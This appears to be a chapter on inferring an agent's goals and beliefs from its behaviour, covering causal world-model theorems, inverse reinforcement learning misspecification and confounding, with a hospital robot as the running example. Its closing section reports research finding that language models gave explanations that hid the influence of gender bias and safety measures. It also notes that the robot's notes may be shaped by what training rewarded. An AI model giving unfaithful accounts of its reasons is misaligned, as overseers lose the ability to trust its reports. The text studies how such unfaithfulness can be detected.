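Suppose the observer knows that a charge is worth 2 to our robot. Staff put the other robot on duty with probability α and tell our robot what α is. Our robot is sure the charger is free when the other robot is off duty. When the other robot is on duty, our robot believes the charger is occupied with probability w, which the observer wants to find. The long corridor is worth 2 × (1 − αw) − 1. If our robot switches to the short corridor when α passes 0.625, then 2 × (1 − 0.625w) = 1, and w is 0.8. An observer who wrongly thought a charge was worth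 1.25 would calculate w as 0.32 from the same switch.

Richens and Everitt prove their theorem about competent agents by repeating this step. They consider an agent that learns which intervention applies and must choose well without retraining. The interventions include setting a variable to a constant, changing it by a fixed rule such as swapping 0 and 1, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and picking one of these changes at random.

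If the agent has zero regret under all these interventions, meaning that no other policy would do better, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. With a small regret δ, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ and which may lack arrows for weak influences. Surprisingly, changes in the agent's decision alone are enough to recover this model, including relations between variables that the agent cannot observe.

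Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who must judge which patients are most at risk. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects. The doctor cannot learn by making random decisions and waiting to see who gets worse. To judge the risks well there, and after any other such change, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

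The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility and that the best decision depends on the environment. It also holds only for "almost all" environments. One exception is a variable that changes how widely delays vary but not their average, when the agent cares only about the average. The variable never affects the agent's choices, so an observer can't infer from them what the agent believes about it. Richens and Everitt show that such exceptions require very specific values for the probabilities and utilities.

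Regret depends on what actually happens, so the theorem covers only agents whose relevant beliefs are nearly true. Suppose the charger is occupied on half of the trips when the other robot is on duty, but our robot believes the figure is 0.8. It then switches to the short corridor too early. When α is just above 0.625, the long corridor is actually worth about 0.375, and the robot loses that much on average by taking the short one. An observer who found that the robot never lost more than 0.1 could rule out an error this large. The switch still reveals the false belief, provided the robot chooses the route it believes is best.

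Levine points out that the theorem does not show whether the agent stores the recovered model anywhere. The theorem assumes that the observer can look up the exact probability of each action under every intervention. One of Levine's open problems is how many trials an observer would need if each trial showed a single action.

### Varying the goal instead

*General agents contain world models* (2025) infers a model of the world from an agent's policy and goals, whereas inverse planning infers the goals from the policy and a model of the world. The result applies to environments where the agent sees the whole current state and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. If the agent does well enough across a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the probability of each next state can be calculated from its policy. Unlike Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, this result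 allows the agent's actions to change its environment.

A choice between two bets can reveal the probability an agent assigns to an event. Suppose the robot can choose between two goals for its next 100 visits to the charger: to find it free more than k times, or at most k times. If the robot believes the charger is free on 70% of visits, it should choose the first goal when k is well below 70 and the second when k is well above. When k is close to 70, the goals are almost equally easy, so a robot that is only roughly competent may choose the wrong one. With more visits, this uncertain region becomes a smaller share of the total, so the observer can infer the robot's estimate more precisely.

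According to Levine, the error in the recovered probabilities falls in proportion to 1/√n for goals that join n smaller goals in sequence, even if the agent usually fails at them. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many smaller goals in the sequence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. These results are of little help with a robot that accepts only delivery orders, because the observer needs an agent that will pursue whatever goal it receives.

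### Two models that fit all the data

Bellot and colleagues assume less. Their observer has data from one environment and wants to predict what the agent will do in another. They assume that the agent is grounded in the environment where the data come from, which means that for every decision d:

P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d))

V stands for all the recorded variables. P gives their real probabilities, and P̂ gives their probabilities in the agent's world model. A grounded robot knows how often each result follows each route, though it may be wrong about why. Such knowledge is plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and error in its environment.

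Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The variable Z describes the patient's blood pressure, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways that nobody records. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. In the table, each pair of numbers gives Y under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1:

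| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcome | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who do well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models give the usual outcomes in the third column, so a grounded system could have either. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose Z was already 1. The models differ on how the other types respond when Z is 1, which nobody has observed. A system with model A would choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, while one with model B would choose treatment 0.

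Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such models can disagree. The preference gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the share of patients the system expects to do well on treatment 1, minus the share it expects to do well on treatment 0. We can find its lowest possible value in three steps:

1. In the data, 40% of patients have Z = 1 and do well on treatment 1. The system may believe anything about the 60% whose Z is usually 0. It must therefore expect treatment 1 to work for between 0.4 and 1 of the patients on the second drug.
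2. Only 20% have Z = 1 and do well on treatment 0, so the system must expect treatment 0 to work for between 0.2 and 0.8 of them.
3. The gap is lowest when treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 as well as possible, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

With the roles reversed, the lowest possible gap of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both this bound and the earlier one of −0.4 are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The data still raise both bounds, which would otherwise be −1. Model B reaches the bound of −0.4 exactly, so no better calculation could raise it.

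For this example, the general formula for the lowest gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is:

P(Z = 1, Y = 1 | do(1)) + P(Z = 1, Y = 0 | do(0)) − 1

If the formula gives a positive value, the observer knows that the system will not choose treatment 0. A positive value is more likely when the new situation is already common in the data. Suppose that Z is 1 for 90% of patients, and that treatment 1 always works for these patients while treatment 0 works half the time. The formula then gives 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, so the observer can predict that the system will choose treatment 1.

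More patients from the same hospital would not narrow the bounds, because they are already calculated for unlimited data. Data from other environments can narrow them if the system is grounded there too. In the medical example, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the bounds do not show which values are more likely.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Bellot and colleagues then change the assumptions one at a time. The table gives the lower bounds on the two gaps:

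| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded system, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Grounded system, Z = 1 for 90% of new patients | −0.55 | −1 |
| Grounded system, Z changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |
| Approximately grounded system, Z fixed at 1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| System with a proxy aim, Z fixed at 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the third row, the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that no data would then let an observer rule out any decision, because the system might interpret the change in any way. This would apply to a robot told only that "the charging arrangements have changed". In the second row, the system also knows how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, and the observer can at least exclude the lowest gaps for treatment 1.

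An approximately grounded system may be slightly wrong about the familiar environment. In the example, the probability it assigns to any event there can be off by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated the bounds by drawing random distributions close to the true one and keeping the lowest gap they found. A direct calculation gives slightly lower bounds, −0.6 and −0.9, because random draws can miss the most extreme cases.

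A system with a proxy aim pursues something related to Y instead of Y itself. Suppose that, under either treatment, the system's measure of success counts at least 90% of the patients with Z = 1 who do well as successes. By that measure, treatment 1 must succeed for at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients, while treatment 0 could succeed for all of them. The gap can therefore be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. If the observer knew nothing about how the proxy relates to Y, both bounds would be −1.

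Knowledge of the causal structure has the opposite effect. In the example, unrecorded differences between patients affect both blood pressure and outcome, so patients with Z = 1 may not be typical. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if a recorded variable accounts for all such common causes and the system knows this. In the simplest case, there are no common causes, so the outcomes of patients with Z = 1 would show what happens when a drug sets Z to 1. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so the gap would be exactly 0.5 and the system would choose treatment 1.

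The main theorems assume that the data include the agent's utility. In the medical example, the observer records whether patients do well and assumes that this is the system's goal. But an agent's goal is a large part of what someone inferring its reasons is trying to find out. Allowing for a proxy goal helps only if the observer knows how closely the proxy follows the recorded outcome.

The theorems also exclude fully deterministic data, in which the agent always makes the same decision in the same situation. If the robot always takes the long corridor when the patients are asleep, the data contain no record of what would have happened if it had taken the short one. Slips or a period of exploration before the robot settles on a policy can provide the missing cases.

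Even in the familiar environment, the observer cannot infer some of the agent's beliefs. A treatment harms a patient, in one common sense, if the patient would have done better on the other treatment. Among patients with Z = 0, each treatment works for a third. A grounded system could believe that the same third of these patients do well on either treatment, in which case treatment 1 harms none of them, or that a different third do well on each, in which case it harms a third of them. The observer cannot tell which it believes. Similarly, a decision is fair, in one sense, if the person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent may believe its decisions are fair in this sense, whatever it does.

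### False beliefs that survive

The beliefs of an agent with settled habits may not be grounded in fact, because the agent never sees what its other options would lead to. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models agents that act on their causal beliefs, observe the results and revise those beliefs. An agent is in a "steady state" when it takes the action that is best according to its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs.

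One example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect. Skipping the ritual once would show them they were wrong, but nobody who held this belief would risk it.

Other false beliefs lead to actions that expose them. In another example, a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. Local people start breeding cobras, many escape, and the actual utility is −5. He cannot explain this with his model, so he adopts a better one and withdraws the bounty. Only his beliefs changed, since he wanted fewer snakes throughout.

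An agent's behaviour can also keep changing while its goals and environment stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between left and right. It believes that one side gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact, both give a reward 50% of the time. After enough tries on the right, the agent concludes that left must be the better side and switches. The same then happens on the left, so the agent keeps switching forever. An observer who did not know the agent's beliefs could easily mistake this for a change in its goals.

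The hospital robot could be in the same position as the tribe. Suppose engineers fit it with quieter motors that no longer wake anyone, but it still believes that driving past the patients' rooms will disturb their sleep. If the robot cares only about quiet, it will keep taking the long corridor while the patients are asleep, so it will never discover its mistake. On afternoons when its battery is also low, an observer who assumes the robot's beliefs are correct will rule out quiet as its reason and wrongly conclude that it took the long corridor because of the charger.

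The observer could send the robot down the short corridor a few times while the patients sleep and let it record that nobody woke. If the robot then chose the short corridor on its own on afternoons when its battery was low, that would be good evidence that it had been taking the long corridor to keep quiet. If it went back to the long corridor, it might have another reason for using it, or it might not have learned anything from those trips.

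## When the observer's causal model is wrong

The observer's calculations use a list of possible reasons, a planner and a causal graph. If one of these contains an error the observer does not know about, the calculation still gives a definite answer, often with a high probability.

### A reason missing from the list

When the charger moved to the short corridor and the robot still went the long way, the probability that it was the quiet-only robot rose to 0.89. That figure assumes the robot wants either quiet or the charger. But the engineers who installed it may have programmed it to use the long corridor as its standard route. This fixed-route robot (H) takes the long corridor with probability 0.95 on every trip, regardless of who is asleep or where the charger is.

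The table covers two long trips, one before and one after the charger moved, and gives all hypotheses equal priors:

| Robot | P(long) before | P(long) after | Product | Posterior without H | Posterior with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Charger only | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Fixed route (H) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | – | 0.56 |

The quiet-only robot is eight times as probable as the charger-only robot in both of the last two columns, so the charger test compared those two correctly. It could not compare them with H, because nobody had listed H. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to 1, so H's share went to the other two, mostly to the quiet-only robot.

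The statistician G. A. Barnard raised the general problem in a discussion published in 1962 (reprinted in *G.A. Barnard*, 2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and he thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

To test H, the observer can leave the charger in the short corridor and move the patients out of the rooms there. Then neither quiet nor charging is a reason to take the long corridor. Robots are also allowed to drive at full speed past empty rooms, so the penalty for going the long way is about 1.6 instead of 1, and a quiet-only robot goes that way with probability 0.1. If the observer also restores the old map and resends the new one, so that an earlier loading failure does not carry over, the probability for a charger-only robot is about 0.08. If the robot goes the long way again, the probability of H rises to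 0.92.

This does not show that the robot is following the engineers' instruction. Any explanation that predicts a long trip every time, such as a wish to avoid a ramp in the short corridor, would fit the robot's behavior equally well. To tell these explanations apart, the observer would have to remove the ramp or change the instruction.

Emptying the rooms tests the model on a held-out situation, one not used to fit it. The most useful held-out situations are those in which every listed reason favours the same action, because the opposite action then counts against the whole list. But no such test can reveal a missing reason that is always present alongside a listed one, as when the robot carries glass vials only while the patients are asleep.

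The result also depends on the observer's prior probability for H. If the prior is 0.01 instead of one third, the probability of H is only 0.20 after the same three trips, and 0.70 after a second long trip past the empty rooms.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

An observer who has never thought of a fixed route can still add the hypothesis "none of these", but Bayes' rule requires the probability of each trip under every hypothesis, and "none of these" doesn't supply one. Suppose the observer gives it a prior of 0.1, splits the rest equally between quiet and the charger, and guesses that an unknown reason would send the robot the long way half the time. After the two trips of the charger test, the probability of "none of these" falls to 0.07, although it is true, because those trips were more probable under the quiet-only hypothesis than under the observer's even guess. One long trip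 past the empty rooms then raises it to 0.28, and a second raises it to 0.67.

The observer therefore gets a warning from this hypothesis only once all the listed reasons predict badly. If the observer then thinks of the fixed route, they can give it some of the probability of "none of these" without changing the odds between quiet and the charger. Because the observer invented the fixed route to explain these trips, new trips are a fairer test of it.

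*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to look for signs that a person has an unknown reason without assigning that reason a probability. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry a cup closer to the table, but the robot's list of possible aims does not include closeness to the table. The method estimates the rationality parameter β together with the person's aims. If the pushes look almost random under every aim on the list, the estimate of β is low, which Bobu and colleagues take as a sign that the list is inadequate.

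The hospital robot shows when this works and when it doesn't. Both trips in the charger test are exactly what a very careful quiet-only robot would make, so the observer would estimate a high β and see no problem. But suppose that, with the charger still in the short corridor, the robot makes ten long trips while the patients are asleep and ten past empty rooms. The best estimate of β is then zero under either listed reason. Even that fits badly, because a careless robot would sometimes take the short corridor, and one choosing at random would make 20 long trips in a row less than once in a million attempts.

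Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can treat an aim missing from its list as slight noise when some listed aim explains the person's behaviour fairly well. A longer list makes this more likely because it offers more ways to fit any one push. They think only much more input from the person can then reveal the problem. Their own experiments used motion-planning tasks with few possible aims.

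*AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own model of the agent's mental states, uses it for inverse planning, and repeatedly adjusts it. Such a system might add a reason that its first model lacked, but only if it can generate that reason.

### A wrong planner

An observer with the right list of reasons can still be wrong about how the robot turns them into actions. In an essay for the Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. They used inverse planning to infer her preferences from her choices, with two different models of how she plans. The first model assumed that she acts rationally apart from random slips. After she had waited six days, it implied with great confidence that the task mattered less to her than the effort of doing it. When she finally did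 the task, the estimate of how much it mattered returned almost to its starting value, because the model now explained her whole history as noise. The second model included a tendency to overvalue the present, and it never led to that confident mistake.

An observer can predict most of an agent's actions and still be wrong about its reasons. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few mistakes about the plan could easily predict fewer. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions most relevant to the person's goals, such as what happens on day 100.

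They also consider actions that the observer wrongly thinks are available. If a steering fault prevents the hospital robot from turning into the short corridor, an observer who does not know about the fault will infer that the robot strongly dislikes that corridor.

Some errors about the planner do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones. Their observer knows the agent's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed planner. They ask whether that reward function makes the same policies optimal as the agent's real one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order:

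| Assumed planner | Optimal policies correct if | Whole ranking correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | the assumption is exactly right | no guarantee, even if the assumption is right |
| Noisily rational | the agent tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | the agent is noisily rational, with any β |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same result, provided the observer allows the rescaled reward function. If the robot's β is 5 and the observer assumes 1.39, the observer will infer values about 3.6 times too large. This causes no trouble if the penalty for distance can grow by the same factor, but an observer who fixes the penalty at 1 will get the wrong weight for quiet.

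Even when the observer gets the optimal policies right, the reasons it infers may be wrong. Suppose the robot for which either reason is enough takes the worse corridor on one trip in ten, however much is at stake, but the observer assumes that it is noisily rational with β = 1.39. When the patients are asleep, the robot goes the long way 90% of the time whether its battery is full or low, so the observer infers in both cases that the long corridor is better by 1.58. The observer correctly identifies the better corridor both times, but wrongly concludes that a low battery adds nothing to the case for the long corridor while the patients sleep. In fact, a low battery raises the difference in value from 1 to 3.

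### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the usual planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions cause. Both results follow from ambiguities that are harmless when the observer's model is right.

Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.91 but the observer thinks it is 0.90. The observer considers a reward function that adds 900 for entering the long corridor and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a factor of 0.90, the later loss is worth 900 at the moment of entry, so it cancels the gain, and this reward function fits the robot's routes as well as one that rewards only quiet. With the real factor, the loss is worth 910, so a robot with this reward function would lose 10 by entering the long corridor and would avoid it.

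The same thing can happen with the occupied charger. A robot that gets 1,000 from an occupied charger and −996 from a free one averages 2 per trip if the charger is occupied on half of all trips. If the charger is actually occupied on 49% of trips, the average is about −18.

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures such errors on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1. Any mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. The paper also proves that if a planner's choices change smoothly with the rewards, a good inference can't be guaranteed when the observed policy is slightly inaccurate. For example, a robot that gains 0.01 from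 the long corridor and one that loses 0.01 both choose almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical although their preferences are opposite.

These are worst cases for an observer who will consider any reward function. An observer who estimates only the weights for quiet and charging would never consider a reward of 900 for entering a corridor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the observer to a list of reward functions may remove such cases, but the list has to include the true one, and it doesn't if the observer has left out one of the agent's reasons.

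In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion. But they first prove that when actions are continuous, such as the exact speed at which a robot drives, a small error in the observer's planner can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the observer has recorded a single speed. The robot might behave almost exactly as the planner predicts, except that if it cares very little about quiet, it strongly prefers a tiny range of speeds around the recorded one. This range is so narrow that it hardly affects the robot's overall behaviour, but it makes the recorded speed strong evidence that the robot cares little about quiet. An observer who relies on the planner would miss this evidence. In general, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its largest possible value.

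This requires a robot with a quirk at exactly the action the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues exclude such robots with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most (2/c) × D, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the agent's real choices and those the planner predicts. A planner that predicts the agent's choices better therefore lowers the limit on the error.

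They also derive limits on D for particular mistakes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.91 mistaken for 0.90, D is at most 4.4. This limit is not very informative, because the divergence between a robot that takes the long corridor 80% of the time and one that takes it 20% of the time is only 0.83. Their experiments provide better evidence. In simple grid worlds, the agent either underestimated how often it would slip or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these cases, small errors in the planner led to small errors in the inferred reward.

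Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the assumed planner came closer to this model.

Each experiment had only one number to infer, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward function and never establish when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring the error by the plain distance between rewards, since two reward functions can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Their optimism is reasonable for an observer who has roughly the right planner and needs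 to estimate one weight, but not for one who is unsure which reasons exist.

### Better planners and ways to check them

Identifying the kind of bias may matter more than knowing its exact strength. *Human irrationality* reports that treating a short-sighted agent as noisily rational led to very poor inferences. In many cases, an observer who knew the agent was short-sighted did much better, even when wrong about how short-sighted it was.

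More data will not correct an observer's wrong assumption about how the agent plans. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in estimating the agent's policy from errors in the assumed link between reward and policy. If the assumed link is wrong, the method still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning, whose choices improve until its average regret disappears. These choices do not generally reveal the agent's full preferences, because they need not show how it ranks the actions it has rejected. Noisily rational choices would reveal more, but to make them perfectly, the agent would already have to know the values of its actions.

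A single β may also be too crude. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of a task, because people demonstrating it to a robot may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. Similarly, the hospital robot might read its battery precisely but only roughly detect whether patients are asleep. An observer using one β for both would mistake the robot's erratic response to sleeping patients for a weak interest in quiet.

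An observer can check the planner on tasks where it already knows the agent's reward, as Shah and colleagues did. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such tasks to learn a direct map from behaviour to rewards, without first choosing a planner. Both methods require the agent to behave in the new task as it did in the known ones.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the inference under different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test with simulated agents that ranged from random to optimal. The researchers fitted each agent's behaviour with four values of β, then compared the probabilities that the agent and the fitted model gave to the best action in held-out situations.

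Here is a sensitivity analysis for the two trips of the charger test:

| Assumed β | Quiet only, without H | Quiet only, with H | Fixed route (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Without H, the quiet-only robot is the more probable one at every value of β, which may reassure the observer. But once the observer includes H, it is more probable than quiet in two of the three rows. Changing β could not have revealed this, because a sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that the observer thinks to vary.

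### Inputs the observer does not see

Take again the nurses' messages after a bad night, when patients sleep late and the robot's battery is often low. Suppose the robot wants only quiet and never slips. Here are 100 mornings:

| | Battery low | Battery full |
|---|---|---|
| After a bad night | 40 trips, all long | 10 trips, all long |
| After a good night | 10 trips, all short | 40 trips, all short |

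An observer who does not know about the messages thinks the patients are awake every morning. The robot takes the long corridor on 80% of mornings with a low battery and 20% of mornings with a full one. A noisily rational charger-only robot with β = 1.39 would produce the same percentages. The observer therefore becomes more confident in the wrong reason, and observing more mornings like these will not reveal the mistake.

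Statisticians use the term "confounding" for this kind of distortion by an unrecorded common cause. An observer who finds the nurses' messages can correct for it by comparing only mornings of the same kind. Within each row of the table, the battery makes no difference.

Researchers in causal imitation learning face the same problem when they train a program to copy an expert who sees things the program does not. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion to choose which recorded variables to take into account at each step. It combines this rule with two inverse reinforcement learning methods and tests the combined methods in several confounded environments. They did much better than earlier causal methods on long tasks, and sometimes better than the expert. Every method that ignored the causal structure failed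 to learn anything useful.

Such a rule needs a causal graph that shows where the hidden influences enter, and an observer who does not suspect that the messages exist will leave them out. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes things that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. Its method uses earlier steps as an "instrument" to deal with the noise, and did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

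An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause without affecting the action in any other way. For the robot, a power cut at the charger that leaves the battery low could be an instrument. If the robot takes the long corridor equally often after power cuts and on other mornings, the battery probably does not influence its route. But this reasoning fails if the power cut also disturbs the patients. The records alone may not show whether it did, so the observer needs to know something about the hospital.

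Both methods are designed to copy the expert's behaviour, which is easier than finding the expert's reasons. A program could learn to take the long corridor after every bad night without representing whether the expert did so for the patients or because of a standing order.

The observer can also calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the pattern. Long trips are four times as common when the battery is low. If the battery has no effect and a single yes-or-no factor accounts for the whole difference, that factor must be at least four times as common on mornings with a low battery. Bad nights just meet this requirement, since they precede 80% of low-battery mornings and 20% of the others. An observer who thinks no hidden factor could be so closely tied to the battery has some reason to trust the original inference, though the calculation cannot show whether such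 a factor exists.

The observer could check more directly by setting the battery level at random before each trip. The robot in the table would then take the long corridor on half of all mornings, whatever its battery level, which would rule out the charger-only explanation. But the observer would still have to discover that the robot was responding to the messages.

The opposite error is to credit an agent with knowledge it lacks, as with the robot's old map. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew would think they wanted a walk instead of a drink.

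### Reasons that do not fit the observer's variables

To add a missing reason or input to its model, the observer needs a variable for it. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that an agent may care about things for which nobody else has a variable. People mostly care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are variables in each person's own model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing outside that model, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy.

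Steinhardt warned that an agent's values are hidden variables in the observer's model, so an error in that model can badly distort the values the observer infers. Wentworth thinks there is a more basic problem, because the things an agent values are variables in the agent's own model, which the observer cannot choose. An observer who adopts the agent's model may predict the world badly, but a better model may have no variable for what the agent cares about. Bellot and colleagues' method gives the agent its own causal model, but that model still uses the variables that the observer has recorded.

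Suppose the builders planned a lift in the short corridor but never built it, and the hospital robot's map shows the lift. The robot takes the long way to keep clear of the lift's doors. The observer's accurate model of the hospital has no lift, so the observer's list of reasons doesn't include "keeping clear of the lift". In the earlier tests, this robot would behave like the fixed-route robot, and the observer would attribute its trips to H.

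Wentworth is mainly concerned with how an AI system could help people get what they value, and a nonexistent lift is a serious obstacle to that. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to explain the robot's action. Once the observer thinks of the lift, they can easily say that the robot took the long corridor to avoid a lift it represented as being there. We explain Othello's action in much the same way, by an infidelity that never happened. A robot is harder to explain if its training has given it a category that matches no human concept. It might group situations by some mixture of light, echoes and door positions that usually occurs when patients are asleep. An observer could then predict most of its routes from "quiet for the patients", even though the robot did not act on that consideration.

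Wentworth thinks that agents with very different views of the world can share some concepts. Even an alien could recognise trees as a pattern, because they repeat and learning about one helps to predict others. The observer can look for similar patterns in the robot's exceptions. If the robot takes the short corridor on most nights when the patients are asleep but the lights are on, light is probably part of what it is responding to.

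The observer can also train a flexible statistical model on all the available records to predict the robot's route without naming any reasons. If it predicts new trips much better than the model of quiet and charging does, the model of quiet and charging is probably missing something. But the comparison does not show what is missing, and the gap could also come from a wrong planner in that model. Steinhardt and Evans point out that simple models of word sequences have predicted language better than models based on sentence structure, even though sentences have structure. A model that names the right reasons could likewise predict worse than the flexible model.

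The comparison also cannot help if the lights always go off when the patients fall asleep, because the robot then takes the same routes whether it is responding to sleep, to darkness, or to a category of its own that includes both.

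## Stated reasons and internal states as further evidence

When the robot's routes don't show whether its reason is sleep or darkness, the observer can still ask the robot for its reason or examine its internal states. Each source adds a measured variable to the causal model. Either measurement can be wrong, so the observer needs to know how often it errs and in which direction.

### What the robot's explanation is worth

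Suppose the robot files a note after each trip. This afternoon the patients were asleep and the battery was low. In its note, the robot gave quiet as its reason for taking the long corridor. Before reading the note, the observer assigned a probability of 0.5 each to the robot being quiet-only and charger-only.

The note is evidence about the robot's reason only if that reason helped to cause its wording. The wording could also come from training, when the nurses who read the notes may have rewarded the ones that mentioned quiet. Suppose that on trips like this one, a quiet-only robot names quiet in 90% of its notes and the charger in the rest, while a charger-only robot names quiet in 60% and the charger in 40%. A note that names quiet then raises the probability of the quiet-only robot from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. A note that named the charger would have been stronger evidence,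 raising the probability of the charger-only robot from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, because the nurses' preference for quiet could not explain it.

Reading more notes helps only if the errors vary from trip to trip. A robot that has learned to write "quiet" every time will keep writing it whatever its actual reason.

The observer can check the notes by changing one circumstance. If the observer wakes the patients but leaves the battery low, and the robot still goes the long way, the patients' sleep made no difference to the route. The earlier note therefore seems to be false, unless either reason alone is enough for this robot, in which case the note was true, so the observer also has to test the two reasons together. The observer can use a record of such checks to judge how far to trust the notes where no experiment is possible, if the notes are equally reliable there.

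### Comparing explanations with effects

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of check into a measure for language models. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, who had different strengths. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In both versions, its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

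The measure compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed question and its answers to the original, averaged over the possible changes. For gender in the nursing example, it is:

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The second number is the share of explanations, across all versions of the question, that present the concept as an influence on the answer. For gender it is 0. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers most.

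Matton and colleagues used a second language model to list the concepts and rewrite the questions, and a statistical model to pool information about similar concepts. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, the explanations of all three hid the influence of safety measures, a pattern that earlier work on the same questions had not reported. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

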